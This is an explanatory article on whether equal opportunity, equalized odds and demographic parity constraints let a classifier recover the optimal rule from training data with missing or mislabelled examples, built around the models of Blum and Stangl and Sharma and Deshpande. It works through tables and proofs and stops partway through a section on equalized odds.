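# Equalized Odds, Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity as remedies for biased training data

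## The three criteria and the ways training data can be biased

Equalized odds, demographic parity and equal opportunity are statistical fairness criteria for classifiers, programs that sort people into two classes such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Each criterion requires some rate, such as the share of applicants a bank accepts, to be the same in two groups. Computer scientists first discussed the criteria as definitions of fair treatment, but since about 2019 a smaller number of papers have examined whether they can also correct for biased training data. A classifier trained on records that misrepresent one group will tend to be wrong about that group, and forcing it to satisfy a fairness criterion may reduce those errors. If so, the constraint would make the classifier more accurate as well as fairer, and even a bank that cared only about its losses would have a reason to adopt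 it.

### Learning from records

A binary classifier h takes the features x of a person (income, debts, years in a job) and returns h(x) = 1 for acceptance or h(x) = 0 for rejection. To build one, an engineer collects records of past cases, each with a label y, where y = 1 marks the good outcome, such as a repaid loan. A computer then searches a family of candidate rules for the one that disagrees with the labels least often. This is called empirical risk minimization, or "plain training" for short, in contrast to training under a fairness constraint.

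No rule predicts every outcome correctly, because two people with identical features can have different outcomes. The most accurate rule on the true population, given the available features, is the Bayes optimal classifier, written h*. For each combination of features, it predicts the outcome that is more common among people with that combination. Plain training comes close to h* if there are many records and they resemble a random sample of the population.

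*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) distinguishes label bias from selection bias. Label bias occurs when something irrelevant, such as race or sex, influences how the labels are produced. Selection bias occurs when the choice of which people enter the data creates a false link between group and outcome. Arrest records are a standard example of label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews crime data against Black Americans, and that poor access to care leaves illness undiagnosed and therefore missing from medical data.

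### The criteria on one table of applicants

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from an advantaged Group A and 100 from a disadvantaged Group B, and somehow knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| of these, accepted | 45 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| of these, accepted | 10 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
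| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 55/100 = 55% | 45/100 = 45% |

The true positive rate is the share of positive-labelled people whom the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of negative-labelled people whom it accepts. The criteria compare these rates across the groups:

- **Equal opportunity:** both groups have the same true positive rate, P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, B).
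- **Equalized odds:** both groups have the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate, P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, B).
- **Demographic parity:** both groups have the same acceptance rate whatever their labels, P(h(x) = 1 | A) = P(h(x) = 1 | B).

The bank's classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity, since it accepts 55% of Group A and 45% of Group B. The bank could achieve demographic parity by accepting ten more people from Group B. If all ten would default, Group B's false positive rate rises to 25/60, or 42%, and equalized odds fails while equal opportunity still holds. If all ten would repay, Group B's true positive rate rises to 100%, and equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail, even though the bank makes fewer mistakes than before.

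The conflict comes from the different repayment rates, 60% and 40%. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only by deciding at random. In the paper's invented mortgage data, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. A classifier that accepts 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups meets all three criteria, but its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

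Demographic parity, whose most common other name is "statistical parity", is the oldest of the three criteria. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formally defined it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mostly to argue that it is too weak. An employer could satisfy it by deliberately interviewing unqualified members of a minority, then cite their failure as a reason not to interview people from that minority in future. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeated this criticism in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and added that demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups. They proposed equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies, and equal opportunity, a relaxation for cases where what matters is that people who deserve the good decision have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group.

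Their argument assumes that the labels are true. The definition of demographic parity doesn't include the label y, so *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, recommends it where flawed measurement has made the labels untrustworthy. The mathematics does not fully support the broader inference that demographic parity is the natural remedy for biased data and that the two criteria of Hardt and colleagues inherit whatever is wrong with the labels. Explaining why requires an exact description of what has gone wrong with the data.

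### Blum and Stangl's model

Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, a paper they first circulated in December 2019, supplied the description on which most later work builds. Group B makes up a share r of the population and Group A the remaining 1 − r. Group A's data is sound. The classifier may see which group a person belongs to, so h* is really a pair of rules, one for each group, and the two may look quite different. (If Group A's best rule were also best for Group B, an engineer could learn it from Group A's sound records and forget about the bias.)

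True labels arise in two steps. First, a person is drawn from the population, and h* predicts that person's outcome. Then, with probability η and independently of everything else, the actual outcome is the opposite of the prediction. This label noise η is below one half, because otherwise h* would not be the best rule. The noise does not make the labels incorrect. If h* accepts an applicant who then fails, the label correctly records a failure that the features did not reveal in advance.

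Blum and Stangl also assume that h* accepts the same share p of each group and has the same η in each. Both groups then have the base rate p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, and h* satisfies all three criteria on the true population. They concede that this strong assumption will not hold everywhere, but support it with examples such as offences that two groups commit at similar rates while the police arrest one group far more often.

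Bias enters the training data after the true labels exist. For example, a firm might train a classifier on past job applicants, with y = 1 for people who would do the job well.

*Under-representation bias* removes members of Group B from the training data. For example, strong candidates from Group B may never apply because they have better offers elsewhere or have heard that the firm is unwelcoming. Each positive example from Group B stays in the data with probability β_POS. In the general version, negative examples from Group B can also be missing, and each stays with probability β_NEG.

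*Labelling bias* leaves everyone in the data but makes some labels wrong. The firm's labels might come from old résumé scores by a hiring manager who marked Group B down. Each positive example from Group B then has probability ν of being labelled negative, but no negative example is labelled positive.

When both operate, removal happens before relabelling. Neither process depends on x, and much of what follows relies on this. A strong candidate with an impressive résumé is as likely to be removed or mislabelled as a strong candidate with an unimpressive one.

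### How plain training goes wrong

Blum and Stangl illustrate the damage with p = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β_POS = 1/3. Out of 1,800 potential applicants from Group B, the best classifier accepts 900, of whom 600 would do well and 300 would not. It rejects the other 900, of whom 300 would have done well. The table shows how these people appear in the firm's files in two separate cases, the first with two thirds of the positives missing and the second with nobody missing but a third of the positives mislabelled (ν = 1/3).

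| Group B | h* accepts: positive | h* accepts: negative | h* rejects: positive | h* rejects: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Two thirds of positives missing | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| One third of positives mislabelled | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 |

Among the people h* would accept, true positives outnumber negatives two to one. Once two thirds of the positives are missing from the data, negatives outnumber positives 300 to 200. On the remaining 1,200 records, h* makes 400 errors (300 accepted negatives and 100 rejected positives), while a rule that rejects everyone in Group B makes only 300. Plain training picks the rule with the fewest errors, so it rejects everyone in the group. Mislabelling has the same result, with 700 errors for h* and 600 for rejecting everyone.

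The change is abrupt. Because η is the same for everyone, the balance of positives to negatives is the same at every point of the region that h* accepts, and it tips everywhere at once. For that region the records still favour acceptance as long as

(1 − η) · β_POS · (1 − 2ν) > η · β_NEG.

With η = 1/3 and no other bias, plain training returns h* until more than half of Group B's positives are missing. Mislabelling causes errors sooner, once ν exceeds one quarter, because each relabelled person both reduces the number of positives and increases the number of negatives. With η = 0, missing positives do no harm, given enough data, because the region h* accepts contains no negatives that could become the majority. If mostly negatives are missing, plain training may make the opposite mistake and accept all of Group B.

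The inequality also explains why having little data on a group need not bias a classifier against it. In Blum and Stangl's model, the bias comes from losing examples with one label faster than examples with the other. Ceccon and colleagues delete members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label, which amounts to setting β_POS equal to β_NEG. The two terms then cancel, and the remaining records, though fewer, lead to the same rule. Their experiments showed this kind of under-representation to be less harmful than its reputation suggests, and label bias to be more harmful.

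### Accuracy measured on biased data

On the firm's files with missing positives, h* misclassifies one person in three, and rejecting everyone misclassifies one in four. In the true population, h* still misclassifies one in three, but rejecting everyone misclassifies one in two. An analyst who tested both rules on a held-out part of the firm's files would report that h*, the fairer rule, is about eight percentage points less accurate on Group B than rejecting everyone, when it is actually nearly seventeen points more accurate.

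Much of the evidence for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy on biased data. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) says that research in the field usually treats the problem as maximizing accuracy subject to a fairness constraint. A constraint can only shrink the set of rules to choose from, so the best rule that satisfies it cannot be more accurate than the best rule overall. That reasoning is sound for errors on the data at hand, but it does not extend to errors in the population if the data is skewed. Wick and colleagues complain that researchers invoke label bias when they design fair classifiers and then forget it when they evaluate them. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for the same reason, and Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, find it unsurprising that removing bias from predictions lowers a score computed from biased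 labels.

None of them shows that the trade-off is always an illusion. Wick and colleagues simulate data in which the groups are equal by design, and they say that enforcing fairness could hurt accuracy where groups really differ.

### The question, and two tests

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) states the goal as finding the classifier that makes the fewest errors on unbiased data when the engineer has only biased data. Blum and Stangl examine a proposal to minimize errors on the biased data, but only among classifiers that satisfy a fairness criterion. The engineer must also check the criterion on the biased data because there is no other data to use.

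A fairness measure computed from corrupted labels can be badly wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found this for programs that outline objects in pictures. When label corruption in a set of face images rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in quality between two groups, measured against the corrupted labels, fell slightly from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Reducing the gap measured against corrupted labels might therefore have widened the real one.

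A constraint checked on biased data achieves recovery if training under it on enough of that data returns h*. Blum and Stangl also define a stricter "strong recovery", which sets upper limits on r and η and requires recovery for all values below them, for any p and for any amount of bias short of erasing or relabelling all of Group B's positives. They identify two ways a constraint can fail, and each gives a test.

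A criterion passes the admissibility test if h* satisfies it when measured on the biased data. If h* does not, the constraint excludes the rule the engineer wants, however much data there is. Demographic parity fails this test in the hiring example. In the files with missing positives, h* accepts 500 of Group B's 1,200 records, or 42%, but half of Group A's, so requiring equal acceptance rates in those files excludes h* before training starts.

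To pass the optimality test, h* must make the fewest errors on the biased data of all the classifiers that satisfy the criterion. It can pass the first test and still fail this one. For example, rejecting every applicant in both groups satisfies all three criteria, since every rate is zero, and it makes fewer errors than h* on Group B's damaged records. But it makes more errors than h* on Group A, whose records are sound, because it also rejects that group's good applicants. Blum and Stangl prove that under equal opportunity h* passes both tests provided Group A is large enough, and η low enough, for the added errors on Group A to outweigh the apparent gain on Group B.

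## Equal opportunity: the proof that it recovers the best classifier

Equal opportunity compares the groups only on people with positive labels. In Blum and Stangl's model, the bias affects Group B's positives at random, so it changes how many there are but not the share of them that a classifier accepts. The proof that equal opportunity recovers h* starts from this fact.

### Why h* passes the admissibility test

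In the true population, h* accepts a share p of Group B, and a fraction 1 − η of those people have positive outcomes. Of the remaining share 1 − p, a fraction η have positive outcomes that h* misses. The true positive rate of h* is therefore

p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η].

Group A has the same rate, because p and η are the same in both groups. Now add the bias. A positive example from Group B reaches the training data with its label intact with probability β_POS(1 − ν), whether h* accepts that person or not. Measured on the biased data, the rate becomes

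p(1 − η)β_POS(1 − ν) / [p(1 − η)β_POS(1 − ν) + (1 − p)ηβ_POS(1 − ν)],

and the common factor cancels. In the hiring example, h* accepts 600 of Group B's 900 true positives. It accepts 200 of the 300 that remain when two thirds are missing, and 400 of the 600 that keep their label when a third are mislabelled. The rate is two thirds every time. β_NEG doesn't appear in the formula at all, so missing negatives have no effect on it either.

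In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) point out that the same cancellation works for every classifier, not only for h*. Under this kind of bias, the gap between the groups that an engineer measures on the biased data equals the gap in the population. The same classifiers therefore satisfy equal opportunity in both, even if the engineer tolerates a small gap.

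The proof depends on labelling errors only turning positives into negatives. Sharma and Deshpande derive a general formula in which Group B's measured true positive rate is a weighted average of its real true positive rate and its real false positive rate. The weight on the false positive rate is the share of recorded positives who are really negative. Blum and Stangl's model sets that share to zero. If the share were 10% in the hiring example, h* would appear to have a true positive rate of 63% in Group B against 67% in Group A, and an exact equal opportunity constraint would exclude it.

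### The two conditions

Blum and Stangl prove that h* also passes the optimality test if two inequalities hold:

- **Rejection condition:** (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG) > 0
- **Acceptance condition:** (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The rejection condition prevents training from rejecting everyone, and the acceptance condition prevents it from accepting everyone.

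Both conditions compare the numbers of recorded positives and negatives. Among the people whom h* accepts in Group A, positives exceed negatives by 1 − 2η per person. In Group B, the corresponding excess is (1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG per person originally present. Plain training needs this number to be positive by itself, but under equal opportunity it is enough for the total over both groups, weighted by group size, to be positive. The acceptance condition requires that recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among the people whom h* rejects, again over both groups together. It matters mainly when the bias has removed Group B's negatives. Neither condition contains p, so the selectivity of h* makes no difference.

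In both versions of the firm's damaged files, Group B's number is −1/9 and Group A's is 1/3, so the rejection condition reduces to r < 3/4. If Group A also supplies 1,800 applicants, rejecting everyone in both groups appears to avoid 100 errors on Group B but adds 300 on Group A.

### The proof

Within a group, a classifier can differ from h* in only two ways. It can reject some people whom h* accepts, who make up a share d of the group, and it can accept some people whom h* rejects, who make up a share e. Noise and bias are uniform among the people h* accepts and uniform among those it rejects, so the classifier's error rate and true positive rate in that group depend only on d and e, not on which people make up those shares.

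**Step 1: shrink the disagreement.** Up to a constant, the true positive rate is (p − d)(1 − η) + eη. It stays fixed if the classifier gives up a share Δ of its extra people and takes back a share Δη/(1 − η) of its dropped people. In Group A, where the labels are sound, this obviously reduces errors, since the classifier now agrees with h* about more people. In Group B one might worry that the biased labels reverse the result. They don't. The number of correctly labelled positives that the classifier accepts hasn't changed, because the exchange was designed to keep it fixed. Mislabelled positives are a constant fraction of all positives, so the number of those accepted hasn't changed either. Only the true negatives are left, and the total effect on Group B's recorded errors is

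−Δ · β_NEG · (1 − 2η)/(1 − η),

which is below zero for any η under one half. With η = 1/3 and every negative still in the files, a classifier that gives up 600 extra people loses 200 positives and 400 negatives. To regain 200 positives it needs to take back only 300 dropped people, who bring 100 negatives with them. It ends up accepting 300 fewer negatives with the same true positive rate.

The exchange can continue until d or e reaches zero. The resulting classifiers may lie outside the family of rules that the computer searches, as Blum and Stangl acknowledge in the published version of the proof. The proof still holds, because these classifiers serve only as a benchmark. If h* makes fewer errors than the improved classifiers, it also makes fewer than the originals.

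**Step 2: match the groups.** Equal opportunity requires eη − d(1 − η) to be the same number in both groups. After the shrinking, each group has only dropped people or only extra people. The number is positive for extra people and negative for dropped people, so the classifier departs from h* in the same direction and by the same share in both groups. Without the constraint, the classifier could reject all of Group B while matching h* in Group A.

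**Step 3: check that errors change along a straight line.** Consider a classifier that drops a share d from each group. Everyone whom h* accepts within a group has the same chance of each recorded label, so each further person dropped changes the expected number of errors by the same amount. The error rate is then a weighted average:

error = (1 − d/p) · error of h* + (d/p) · error of rejecting everyone.

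A straight line segment has its lowest point at one of its ends. The same reasoning applies to accepting extra people, where the far end is accepting everyone.

**Step 4: compare the three remaining candidates.** These are h*, rejecting everyone, and accepting everyone. The first two differ only on the people h* accepts. Among those people, h* misclassifies the recorded negatives, and rejecting everyone misclassifies the recorded positives. So h* makes fewer errors exactly when the people it accepts, counted over both groups, include more recorded positives than recorded negatives, which is the rejection condition. Comparing h* with accepting everyone gives the acceptance condition in the same way.

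Blum and Stangl add that the result is tight. If either condition fails outright, the corresponding constant classifier beats h* on the biased data, so training under equal opportunity makes the same decision about everyone in both groups. Plain training would do better because it would at least classify Group A correctly.

### How much bias the constraint can absorb

An engineer doesn't know β_POS, β_NEG or ν, so can't check the conditions directly. But r is usually known, and η can be estimated from Group A's unbiased records, since the model gives both groups the same noise. Strong recovery sets limits only on r and η. Blum and Stangl prove that if Group B is at most a quarter of the population, equal opportunity recovers h* for every η below 1/3. If it is at most a third, η must be below 1/4.

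These are two points on a curve. The rejection condition is hardest to satisfy when no examples are missing and nearly all of Group B's positives are labeled negative. Group B's number is then close to −1, and the condition becomes η < (1 − 2r)/(2(1 − r)). If the only bias is missing examples, the strictest form of the condition is η < (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| Group B's share r | Highest safe η, any mix of missing and mislabelled examples | Highest safe η, missing examples only |
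|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | recovery certain only at η = 0 | 0.33 |

A large Group A helps because the constraint links the two groups' mistakes, so a classifier can't reject all of Group B without also rejecting Group A. The apparent gain from rejecting Group B grows with r, while the real loss from rejecting Group A grows with 1 − r. Noise weakens this protection because, when η is close to one half, h* is barely better than a constant rule even on Group A, and abandoning it there loses little accuracy.

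Mislabelling is more dangerous than loss here too, and losing more data can even be safer than losing less. Sharma and Deshpande plot the conditions for r = 1/4, a very high noise of 0.45 and ν = 0.05. If all of Group B's negatives remain, recovery needs about 30% of its positives to remain as well. If a third of the negatives are also missing, any share of positives will do. Once Group B has little weight in the error count, it can no longer outvote Group A, and its few surviving records still show which of its members are the better prospects. (The records have to be numerous enough to show it, which the theory takes for granted.)

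### Bias as a change of scale

The proof above relies on every person having the same noise. Sharma and Deshpande found a different proof that applies more generally. They use the class probability s, the chance that a person with given features and group has a positive outcome. In Blum and Stangl's model, s is 1 − η for people h* accepts and η for those it rejects.

Take the members of Group B with a particular class probability s. A fraction sβ_POS of them are positives who remain in the data, (1 − s)β_NEG are negatives who remain, and a share 1 − ν of the remaining positives keep their label. In the biased data, the class probability of these people is therefore

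s′ = (1 − ν)s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β_NEG/β_POS.

This function always rises with s, so the bias lowers or raises everyone's apparent chances but never puts a weaker candidate above a stronger one. In the files with missing positives, c is 3. People with a true class probability of 2/3 appear to have one of 2/5, and people with 1/3 appear to have 1/7. Plain training accepts only people above one half, so it rejects everyone. But the ranking is unchanged, so any cut-off between 1/7 and 2/5 would give the right decisions for Group B.

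Equal opportunity can supply such a cut-off. The most accurate classifier under this constraint accepts people whose class probability exceeds a threshold, and the threshold may differ between the groups. *Practical Estimation* is one of several papers to use this known result: *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) writes each threshold as one half plus a correction that depends on how strictly the engineer enforces the criterion. Since the bias preserves the order within Group B, a threshold on the biased class probability is equivalent to some threshold on the true one. Sharma and Deshpande calculate that the thresholds on the true scale are

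- Group A: 1 / [2 − λ/((1 − r)q)]
- Group B: 1 / [1 + (1 − 2ν)/c + λ/(β_NEG · r · q)]

where q is the base rate and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a reward for accepting recorded positives from Group B and an equal charge for accepting them from Group A. Raising λ lowers the threshold for Group B and raises it for Group A.

Nobody in the model has a class probability strictly between η and 1 − η, so a threshold anywhere in that gap produces h*. It remains to find a single λ that puts both thresholds in the gap. In the hiring example, with groups of equal size, Group A's threshold is in the gap for λ between −1/4 and 1/8, and Group B's for λ between 1/24 and 5/12. These ranges overlap, and at λ = 1/12 both thresholds are 0.6 on the true scale, which for Group B corresponds to 1/3 on the biased scale. With plain training (λ = 0), Group B's threshold is 0.75, which nobody in the group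 reaches.

In general, the two ranges of λ overlap if and only if the rejection and acceptance conditions hold. Sharma and Deshpande then show that, under those conditions, no λ can push both thresholds above the gap or both below it. If one threshold were above the gap and the other below, one group's true positive rate would be higher than under h* and the other's lower, which violates equal opportunity. So the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Blum and Stangl had already remarked that their theorem is tight, and Sharma and Deshpande prove it. They use the same method to prove a theorem for demographic parity, with different conditions.

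### Noise that varies from person to person

Uniform noise is an odd assumption because it implies that a bank is as sure about a surgeon with no debts as about an applicant who barely qualifies. Sharma and Deshpande replace it with Massart noise, in which noise levels can differ from person to person but none exceeds a ceiling δ, which is below one half. Recovery then follows from the same two conditions, with δ in place of η. Here the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since most people may have noise levels far below δ.

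The theorem still needs two assumptions. The first is a gap around one half, which excludes populations in which some applicants have a nearly even chance of a positive label. The second is that h* satisfies equal opportunity in the true population. Equal acceptance rates and equal base rates do not guarantee this, although Sharma and Deshpande treat it as a consequence of them. Suppose h* accepts half of each group, with noise of 10% throughout Group A and 30% throughout Group B. Both base rates are one half, yet the true positive rates are 90% and 70%. The theorem is sound if equal opportunity for h* is added as an explicit assumption.

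*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) shows that the assumption holds when, among people with the same outcome, the class probability has the same distribution in both groups. The most accurate rule that can use group membership then satisfies equal opportunity, even if one kind of error counts more than the other. Blum and Stangl's model meets this condition. Real groups often won't, and unequal base rates alone violate it.

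### Classifiers that may abstain

For populations that have no gap, Sharma and Deshpande introduce a classifier that may abstain and pass the case to a human. Its loss is 1 for each error and δ, below one half, for each abstention. The best such classifier accepts people whose class probability is at least 1 − δ, rejects those at δ or below, and abstains on everyone between. Their theorem covers any population in which this classifier accepts the same share of positives in both groups. If the rejection and acceptance conditions hold with δ in place of η, ordinary training under equal opportunity on the biased data is supposed to produce a classifier that agrees with the abstaining classifier on everyone for whom the latter makes a decision. A smaller δ makes the conditions easier to meet but leaves more people without a guarantee.

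The theorem needs one more assumption than it states. A step in the proof relies on nobody having a class probability between δ and 1 − δ, which is precisely where the abstentions are. Suppose δ = 0.25 and Group B is 5% of the population, with almost no bias in the data:

| Chance of a positive outcome | Share of Group A | Share of Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
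| 10% | 40% | 0% |

Both base rates are 55%, and the abstaining classifier accepts 82% of the positives in each group, so the stated requirements hold. But the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity also accepts Group A's borderline tenth, which raises that group's true positive rate to 93%. To match that rate in Group B, it has to accept three fifths of the people there who have a 20% chance of being positive, all of whom the abstaining classifier rejects. Group B is so small that these errors reduce overall accuracy less than rejecting Group A's borderline cases would.

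The guarantee does hold if the class probability has the same distribution in both groups. Equal true positive rates then amount to using the same cut-off for both groups on the true probability scale, and the two conditions keep that cut-off between δ and 1 − δ. Even so, the guarantee covers only clear cases, so borderline people may still get a different decision from the one h* would give them.

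### Restricted families of rules

So far the classifier could be any function of the features and the group. In practice an engineer chooses a family, such as linear rules or small decision trees, and the best member of that family may not be a threshold on the class probability. Sharma and Deshpande therefore assume that the best member is *robust*, meaning that it remains the best after any small order-preserving distortion of the class probabilities, up to a limit set by a number ε. If it also satisfies equal opportunity and the groups have equal base rates, their theorem shows that equal opportunity recovers it under two conditions like the earlier ones, with ε in place of the noise.

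If r = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and no examples are missing, those conditions allow up to a quarter of Group B's positives to be mislabeled. Robustness alone would protect plain training only up to 5%, so the constraint helps considerably. The theorem is much narrower for missing examples. It requires β_POS to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of β_NEG, so the data must lose positives and negatives at almost the same rate, and loss at exactly the same rate was already harmless without the constraint. The hiring example, in which only positives are missing, is far from meeting this requirement.

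Robustness is also a strong assumption. If a population contains people at every level of class probability, even a slight distortion will usually change the best linear rule a little, and the theorem requires the rule to stay exactly the same.

### Bias applied again and again

Data often passes through several biased stages. A firm might lose some Group B applicants at the application stage, mark others down at interview, and then do the same the next year with a model trained on the results. Sharma and Deshpande model this by applying Blum and Stangl's bias t times. They conclude that if every round removes even a few negatives, recovery must eventually fail, and they calculate a maximum number of rounds.

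That maximum conflicts with their own theorem for a single round. Several rounds of random removal and relabelling are equivalent to one round with larger amounts of each, so the single-round conditions still apply. Suppose r = 1/4 and η = 0.2, and each round removes 10% of Group B and relabels 10% of its remaining positives. Their formula gives a maximum of 13 rounds. After 20 rounds, 12% of Group B is left and 88% of its remaining positives are labelled negative, but the left-hand side of the rejection condition is still about 0.43, which is above zero. No finite number of rounds can prevent recovery here, because r and η are within the range that Blum and Stangl proved safe for any amount of bias. The mistake seems to be that the proof keeps λ fixed as the rounds accumulate, whereas training picks a new λ for each data set.

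Equal opportunity has a limit when Group B is larger. With r = 0.4, η = 0.2, nobody missing and 10% of the remaining positives relabelled in each round, the rejection condition holds for 26 rounds and then fails, whereas plain training would fail after four.

### Unlimited data

All of these theorems assume unlimited data. Blum and Stangl do not address how many records an engineer needs or how a computer could find the best constrained classifier efficiently. Sharma and Deshpande list the effect of bias on the required number of records as future work.

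The omission matters because the constraint depends on Group B's recorded positives, which the bias makes scarce. In the 20-round case, a firm that started with 1,000 positive examples from Group B would have about 15 left with the correct label. A true positive rate of 80% measured on 15 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Because of this sampling error, h* would almost never have exactly equal measured rates in the two groups, so an engineer who required exact equality would exclude it. A tolerance of 10 or 20 points would admit h*, but it would also admit classifiers that really do treat Group B worse.

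## Equalized odds: sound when examples are missing, unsound when labels are wrong

Equalized odds adds to equal opportunity the requirement that the groups have the same false positive rate. An engineer has to compute that rate from the people recorded as negative. If the bias only removes examples from Group B, the group's recorded negatives are a random sample of its true negatives. If the bias also mislabels positives as negative, the recorded negatives include people who should have counted as positive, and h* no longer has the same measured false positive rate in both groups.

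### Missing examples

In the true population, h* accepts a share pη of Group B who are negative and rejects a share (1 − p)(1 − η) who are negative. Random removal keeps each of these people with probability β_NEG, whichever side of h* they are on, so the measured false positive rate is

pηβ_NEG / [pηβ_NEG + (1 − p)(1 − η)β_NEG],

and β_NEG cancels. In the hiring files with two thirds of the positives missing, h* accepts 300 of Group B's 900 negatives, the same third as in Group A. If half the negatives were missing too, it would accept 150 of 450. The true positive rate also survives removal, as the proof for equal opportunity showed, so h* passes the admissibility test.

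For the optimality test, Blum and Stangl state that equalized odds recovers h* under the same condition as equal opportunity when positives are missing. They give no separate proof, but a short one also covers missing negatives. Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. So if h* satisfies equalized odds and makes the fewest errors of any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, it also makes the fewest errors of any that satisfies equalized odds. The rejection and acceptance conditions, with ν = 0, are therefore sufficient. They are also necessary, because the constant classifiers that make fewer errors than h* when a condition fails also satisfy equalized odds.

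Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, restate the theorem for equalized odds with only positives missing, but print the rejection condition without its final −ηβ_NEG. In that form it would hold for every η below one half, however severe the bias, which is too generous. (The values they use in their simulations, r = 0.2 and η = 0.4, meet the correct condition as well.)

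The same argument works when noise varies from person to person, as in the theorem of Sharma and Deshpande, provided no labels are wrong. It needs no separate assumption that h* has equal false positive rates in the true population. A group's acceptance rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by the base rate, so if the groups have equal acceptance rates, base rates and true positive rates, their false positive rates must be equal too.

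So with missing examples and unlimited data, the second requirement does no harm, but it doesn't help either, because the classifiers it excludes would have performed worse than h* anyway.

### Mislabelled positives

Now suppose that half of Group B's positives are recorded as negative, with p = 1/2, η = 0.2 and nobody missing. For 1,000 members of the group, the records look like this:

| Group B | h* accepts: positive | h* accepts: negative | h* rejects: positive | h* rejects: negative |
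|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Half of positives mislabelled | 200 | 300 | 50 | 450 |

The true positive rate of h* is still 80% (200 out of 250), but its measured false positive rate has doubled from 20% (100 out of 500) to 40% (300 out of 750). This is because h* accepts most positives, including most of the mislabelled ones, and each mislabelled person it accepts now counts as a false positive. The false positive rate in Group A is still 20%, so equalized odds, checked on these records, excludes h*.

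With all the biases operating, the measured false positive rate of h* in Group B is N₁/(N₁ + N₀), where

- N₁ = p[ηβ_NEG + (1 − η)β_POSν] counts the recorded negatives whom h* accepts, and
- N₀ = (1 − p)[(1 − η)β_NEG + ηβ_POSν] counts those whom h* rejects.

The general formula of Sharma and Deshpande gives the same number more quickly and applies to any classifier. Let w be the share of Group B's recorded negatives who are really positive. Then

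measured false positive rate = (1 − w) × true false positive rate + w × true positive rate.

In the example, w is 250/750, or one third, and the formula gives (2/3)(0.2) + (1/3)(0.8) = 0.4. Any classifier better than chance has a true positive rate above its false positive rate, so mislabelling makes every useful classifier look worse on Group B than it is. When η is below one half, the true and false positive rates of h* differ, so an exact equalized odds constraint excludes h* for any ν above zero.

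Once some labels are wrong, missing examples also affect the measured rate, because they change w. If half of Group B's true negatives were missing as well, w would rise to one half and the measured rate to 50%. If half of its positives were missing instead, the rate would be 32%.

### When h* is perfect

Low noise makes recovery easier under equal opportunity, but it does not help here. Blum and Stangl illustrate the problem with η = 0, where h* predicts every true outcome correctly. In Group A, h* has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Equalized odds requires Group B's classifier to have the same two rates, measured on Group B's records.

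No such classifier exists. All of Group B's recorded positives are among the people h* accepts, so a true positive rate of 1 requires accepting all of those people. But they include the mislabelled positives, and each one accepted counts as a false positive. Because mislabelling doesn't depend on x, the mislabelled positives have the same kinds of features as the correctly labelled ones. To bring the false positive rate down to 0, the classifier would have to reject everyone h* accepts, which would also reduce its true positive rate to 0.

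Take p = 1/2 and ν = 0.4. In Group B, h* accepts 500 of every 1,000 people, of whom 300 are recorded as positive and 200 as negative. Plain training still returns h*, because most of the people it accepts are recorded as positive, and h* makes no mistakes on the true population. Under equalized odds, the best available option is to keep h* for Group B, where its measured false positive rate is 200/700, and to give Group A the same rate by accepting two sevenths of its negatives. One in seven decisions in Group A is then wrong, although its data was sound and a perfect rule for it was available.

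### How the errors move to Group A

When h* is imperfect, constrained training does the same thing in a slightly more complicated way. With η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5 again, and 3,000 members in Group A, training can keep h* for Group B, where its measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 40%. But it then has to raise Group A's false positive rate from 20% to 40% while holding its true positive rate at 80%.

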